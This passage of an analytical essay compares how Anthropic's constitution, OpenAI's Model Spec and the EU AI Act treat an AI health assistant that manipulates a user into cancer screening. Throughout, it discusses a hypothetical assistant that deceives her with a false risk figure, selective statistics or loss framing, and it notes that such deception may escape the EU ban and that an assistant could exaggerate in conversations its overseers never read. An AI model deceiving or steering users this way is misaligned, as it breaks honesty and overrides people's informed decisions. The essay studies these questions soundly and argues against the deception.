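The warning that gives both risks is harder to judge. Cancer is a good reason to worry, so the warning seems to be an accurate and relevant appeal to emotion. But the assistant could have presented the same figures as a gain, by telling Edna that screening would cut her risk from 10 in 1,000 to 7. If it presented them as a loss because it predicted that she would react more strongly, it would be relying on her loss aversion, even though every word was true. A strict reading of the constitution would prohibit this as exploiting a bias, while a looser reading would permit it as an accurate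 emotional appeal, and the constitution doesn't specify which reading is correct.

The assistant could avoid the problem by giving Edna the figures as both gains and losses. In trials, loss-framed messages have worked only slightly better than gain-framed ones, so this would probably reduce bookings only a little.

Claude can still choose what to emphasise. Askell and colleagues imagine someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asking whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily reply that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared. Someone with a difficult diagnosis may not want to hear the odds that a treatment will work, so Claude can gently find out what they want to know before mentioning the odds.

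Choosing what to emphasise out of kindness to the pet's owner seems different from quoting only the 43 per cent to Edna. The owner has no decision left to make about the pet and is not left with a false belief about what happened. Edna is still deciding, and the missing figure could change her mind.

The rule is also less clear about defaults. Suppose the assistant filled in a booking form for Edna and sent it unless she objected within a day. It would be relying on her inertia without trying to persuade her, so the ban on certain persuasion techniques might not apply. The constitution's broader description of manipulation does cover influence on people's actions, but it doesn't settle whether a default uses "illegitimate means", which was the question in the dispute about Ruth's pension.

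### OpenAI's rule against steering

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), forbids an assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Steering can include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis.

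OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two updates to the document since then. The December 2025 update was mainly about teenagers, and the August 2026 update also dealt with false premises and with how models describe their own abilities. Neither description mentions the rule on steering, but both updates included minor edits that OpenAI doesn't list.

The 2025 version says the assistant should support users' explorations "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions". That seems to rule out frightening Edna into a screening with an exaggerated warning, even if she has asked for help staying healthy. On their own, the words "of its own" might leave room for this kind of benevolent manipulation, because the warning could be said to serve Edna's agenda rather than the assistant's.

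Read literally, OpenAI's rule might even forbid giving Edna the true figures in order to get her to book. This would make it stricter than Anthropic's, which lets Claude use good arguments to change what people do. OpenAI probably doesn't intend this, since its assistants should volunteer facts that would materially change a user's understanding and may argue for a conclusion when asked. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that taxes are bad and challenges the assistant to change their mind, and the assistant is right to try. If Edna asked an assistant to talk her into the screening, it could make an honest attempt.

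By default, OpenAI also tells its models not to lie, including by leaving out important facts, but users and developers can override this. The developer of a health app might therefore try instructing the assistant to exaggerate for users' own good. OpenAI's other commitments restrict this. The company promises not to allow its models to be used for large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and its usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception.

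The two companies take similar positions on paternalism. When a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, OpenAI wants the assistant to help them think about what has changed, and treats telling them the relationship is over as a violation. If an assistant shouldn't make that decision for the user, it has even less justification for secretly steering them toward one.

Microsoft joined them in September 2026 with a 37-page draft code for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code focuses on human control and is meant to guide the development of models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts in *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026). But human control doesn't ensure honest persuasion, because an assistant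 that engineers can correct or shut down at any time could still exaggerate Edna's risk in a conversation that none of them read.

All these documents describe how companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with its Model Spec in 87 per cent of tests, up from 72 per cent for the older GPT-4o. The tests cover many kinds of behaviour, from tone to safety, so they don't show how often either model manipulates people. Anthropic also accepts that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

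### What the EU bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some manipulation by AI systems, but only where it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That February the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the ban. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the ban means.

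The ban applies only if four conditions are met. The first is that the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The guidelines say manipulative techniques are typically designed to exploit cognitive biases or other weaknesses, so the Commission's idea of manipulation is close to Anthropic's. A company can't necessarily avoid the ban by showing that nobody there planned the manipulation, because the guidelines recognise that a system may learn such techniques in training. The false figure the assistant gives Edna is a deceptive technique. The 43 per cent figure may be one too, since true information can still mislead.

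The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour. This means appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, and so leading her to make one she otherwise wouldn't have made. Edna's case meets this condition too, because she can't make an informed decision about screening if she thinks her risk is ten times what it really is, and she wouldn't have booked without the false figure.

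The assistant deceived Edna, but the case against it fails because it is hard to argue that it did her significant harm. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its significance depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be reversed. Edna had a fright and an uncomfortable test, but they saved her life.

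Finally, the harm must come from the distorted behaviour. If a car seriously injured Edna on her way to the clinic, that harm wouldn't count, even though she wouldn't have been on that road without the assistant's lie. The lie made such an accident no more likely than an honest reminder would have. An injury from the screening itself would count, because it is a known risk of the decision that the assistant manipulated her into.

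The guidelines contain an example very like Edna's, in which a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards a healthier life and get them to give up habits such as smoking. They may suffer some discomfort and stress while quitting, but the Commission doesn't consider this significant harm, because it is temporary and the long-term benefit to their health outweighs it. In another example, a music service infers listeners' moods and picks songs to match, but avoids playing too many depressing ones. The Commission doesn't think this is likely to cause significant harm either.

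The smoking example is a clear case of the paternalistic exception. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act allows a chatbot to use subliminal influence on smokers, apparently because it benefits them, although even Thaler and Sunstein reject such influence.

The example is less helpful when the benefits and harms fall on different people. Suppose the assistant gives its exaggerated warning to 100,000 people, and 5,000 more of them get screened than would have after honest advice. At the rates assumed for Edna, this prevents 15 deaths. But if the screening is a colonoscopy, and one in every 1,000 causes a serious injury, five people are injured because an AI system deceived them. The smoker experiences both the discomfort and the better health, so it makes sense to weigh one against the other. It is less obvious that a company could defend itself to the five injured people by citing the 15 deaths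 prevented, and Article 5(1)(a) doesn't mention offsetting harm to one person with benefits to another.

### Not prohibited by one article

An AI system that falls outside Article 5(1)(a) has only avoided one ban. The guidelines describe some influence as lawful persuasion, such as personalised recommendations from a system that is open about how it works and lets users control it. The exaggerated warning doesn't fit that description because it is deceptive. It falls outside the ban only because it isn't likely to do enough harm.

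Other EU laws may still forbid it. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans businesses from misleading consumers in ways likely to change what they buy, whether or not this causes significant harm. If a private clinic's assistant used the false figure to sell Edna a screening, the clinic would probably be breaking that law even though the screening saved her life. A public health service that sells nothing might not be breaking it. Data protection law also restricts the use of health records, so it could be unlawful for an assistant to search Edna's records for whatever would frighten her most.

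The table shows how the two companies' rules and Article 5(1)(a) would probably apply to each warning. The last row adds the case of a man too frail to have a colonoscopy safely.

| Warning | Claude's constitution | Model Spec (October 2025) | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true risks, worded as a loss | Probably allowed | Allowed as information, doubtful as an attempt to get her to book | Not prohibited |
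| Only the 43 per cent | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not prohibited if she isn't likely to be harmed |
| False figure, and Edna benefits | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not prohibited |
| False figure, and the frail man has a colonoscopy that injures him | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably prohibited |

Under the companies' rules, giving the false figure is wrong whoever hears it. Article 5(1)(a) can prohibit it for the frail man but not for Edna, so the assistant would have to know which of them it was talking to. A regulator may also have to wait for injuries, or predict them, before acting, whereas someone checking whether the assistant follows Anthropic's rule could compare its figure with the true one the same day.

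It also makes sense for a law to be narrower than a company's rules for its own product. The EU law applies to every AI system used in the EU, including games, shops and music services, and breaking it can cost a company millions. If Article 5(1)(a) banned every use of a bias, companies might have to defend the order of every list and the wording of every reminder in court. Anthropic can set stricter rules for Claude because an overly strict rule would usually, at worst, make the assistant less persuasive.

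The loss can still be serious. In the example of 100,000 people, honest advice leads to 15 more deaths than the exaggerated warning, at least if nobody finds out about the exaggeration. Following Anthropic's rule means accepting this kind of loss in exchange for an assistant that people have reason to believe, including when it tells them something frightening that is true.
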